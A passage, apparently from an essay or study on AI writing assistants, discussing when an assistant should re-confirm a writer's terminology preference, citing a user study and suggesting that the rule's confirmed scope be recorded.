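A fixed expiry date would therefore work poorly, since the same rule may need checking in a long report but not in a short email sent the same day. The assistant has better reason to check when the audience or kind of document changes, or when an edit contradicts the rule, such as the writer changing a "clients" back to "customers". That edit may be an exception, or the writer may no longer want the rule. Participants in Dey and colleagues' study disagreed about how an assistant should respond to a revised preference. About a quarter wanted it to accept the change and move on, and another quarter wanted it to check first.

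To tell whether the situation has changed, the assistant should record, along with the rule, which document the writer confirmed it for, who would read that document, and which places the writer saw. If the writer confirmed "clients" after seeing only the legal chapter, the assistant should still ask before changing the brochure.
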